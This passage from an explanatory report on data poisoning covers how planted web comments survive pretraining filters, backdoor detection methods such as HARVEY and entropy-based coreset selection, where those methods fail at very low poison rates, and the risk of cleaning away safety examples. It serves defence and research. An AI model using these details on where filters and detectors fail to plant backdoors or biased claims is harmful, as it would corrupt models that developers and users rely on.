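| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying these shares gives 0.13%, the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would put a comment into the training data. A further deduplication step made no difference. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%), but an attacker would have to reach every page with comments to poison that many documents. The true chance may be lower, because in a separate count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. The results come from a single pipeline.

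The rule-based, language and quality filters removed 94.5% of pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with the original comments. The number of poisoned pages therefore fell about 18-fold, but their share of the remaining pages with comments barely changed. Developers who replace the discarded text by collecting more web pages would bring back much of the poison.

Graf and colleagues compare the number of comments that might get through with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. The comparison is loose, because the comments averaged about 38 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. No one has shown that 250 short comments can plant the same backdoor.

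Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. In a separate test, random characters survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents and trigger strings in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore much better at removing strange strings than false or biased claims.

The researchers suggest filtering comments separately from a page's main text and comparing snapshots of the same page over time to find new comments. They did not test either idea.

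### Detecting poisoned examples during training

A model often learns a backdoor faster than its main task because the link between trigger and response is simple. Its loss on poisoned examples therefore falls early, and some defences use this to find them. However, some clean examples are just as easy to learn, so no fixed loss threshold exactly separates poisoned examples from clean ones.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, deal with this overlap by deliberately training a model to have the backdoor. Their method, HARVEY, works on image classifiers:

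1. Train a model normally and select the half of the images with the lowest loss, which includes most of the poisoned ones.
2. Train a new model on the selected images, and train it to get the others wrong.
3. Use this model to choose a more heavily poisoned selection, and repeat for 20 rounds.
4. Remove the images that the final model finds easy, after using the first round's model to rescue some clean ones.
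5. Train a fresh model on what remains.

HARVEY caught 99.7% of the poisoned images on average in tests on a collection of 50,000 small photographs, mostly with 10% of them poisoned. At that rate, about 15 of 5,000 poisoned images would remain. The attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 2%, but about a third of the removed images were clean.

A newer method selects clean examples to keep. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, measure how uncertain the model is about each image:

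entropy = −Σ *p* × log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each possible label. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. The method averages each image's entropy over 40 epochs, keeps the images with the highest averages (about 55% of the collection), and trains a new model on them. At a poison rate of 5%, the attack success rate averaged 1.8% across eight kinds of attack, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

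At a poison rate of 1%, the model learned the backdoor more slowly, so the early difference in loss between poisoned and clean images was smaller. Some poisoned images went undetected, but the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

Zhao and Wressnegger did not test this newer method with less than 1% of the data poisoned, which is still 500 images in that collection. In the largest pretraining run by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the data, a share about 6,000 times smaller. Each document appeared only once, so no one could track its loss or entropy across epochs. The backdoor began to work only in the second half of training, too late for an early warning. Low loss would also be a poor warning sign in web text, because licences and page templates become easy to predict too.

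These methods are therefore better suited to fine-tuning data, where poison rates can be higher and several epochs are common. The evidence for text is still limited. In a small test of the newer method on a sentiment classifier, attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time with one kind of trigger and 12.7% with another.

A defence can also lower accuracy when the data isn't poisoned. On 100,000 unpoisoned images, ordinary training gave 62.2% accuracy. Five earlier defences, including HARVEY, reduced this to between 37.5% and 60.9%, and the newer method reduced it to 61.2%.

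### Testing the mixture

A dataset that seems harmless when a model trains on it alone can have a different effect in a mixture, as Clarke and colleagues found with their number lists. Developers should therefore test the combination of datasets they plan to use. They should run the test for the planned number of epochs and include any later training, because some backdoors appear only after many epochs or after fine-tuning.

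Testing every combination is rarely possible, since ten datasets can form 1,023 different mixtures. It takes less compute to train one model on the full mixture and ten more that each leave out one dataset. If an unwanted behaviour disappears when a dataset is left out, that dataset contributes to it. This approach can fail when two datasets each contain enough poisoned data to plant the same backdoor, because removing either one leaves the backdoor in place.

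Developers can save computation by running these tests on a small model, but a clean result may not carry over to a larger model, which may need fewer poisoned examples to learn a backdoor. Even a test on the full-sized model can miss a backdoor if the tester does not know the trigger. Mixture tests are more useful for finding changes that appear without a trigger, such as a new bias or a loss of refusals.

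### The cost of removing rare data

Strict cleaning can also remove rare examples that a model needs. Feldman and Zhang's experiments with photographs suggest that removing examples because they look unusual can do more harm than removing the same number at random.

Deduplication has a similar risk. Lee and colleagues did not study its negative effects, but they note that some tasks depend on memorization, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up. They also warn that the same credit to a source often appears in many documents, so removing repeated passages might delete the credit and leave the content. Removing copies of text about an obscure subject also lengthens the gap between exposures, perhaps beyond the limit Chang and colleagues proposed for learning a fact. Average loss on held-out text might not reveal that a model failed to learn obscure facts, because they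 make up so little of the text.

Safety examples are especially easy to remove by accident. They often contain harmful requests, so a filter for harmful language may discard them and the refusals they teach. Many refusals also use the same wording, which could make short examples look like near-copies. Losing even 150 examples can matter, because Pham and colleagues got most of their safety improvement from the first few hundred.

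Developers can reduce this risk by labelling safety examples before cleaning the data and counting how many remain after each step. They can also rewrite some harmful text to explain the danger instead of deleting it, as Sam and colleagues did.
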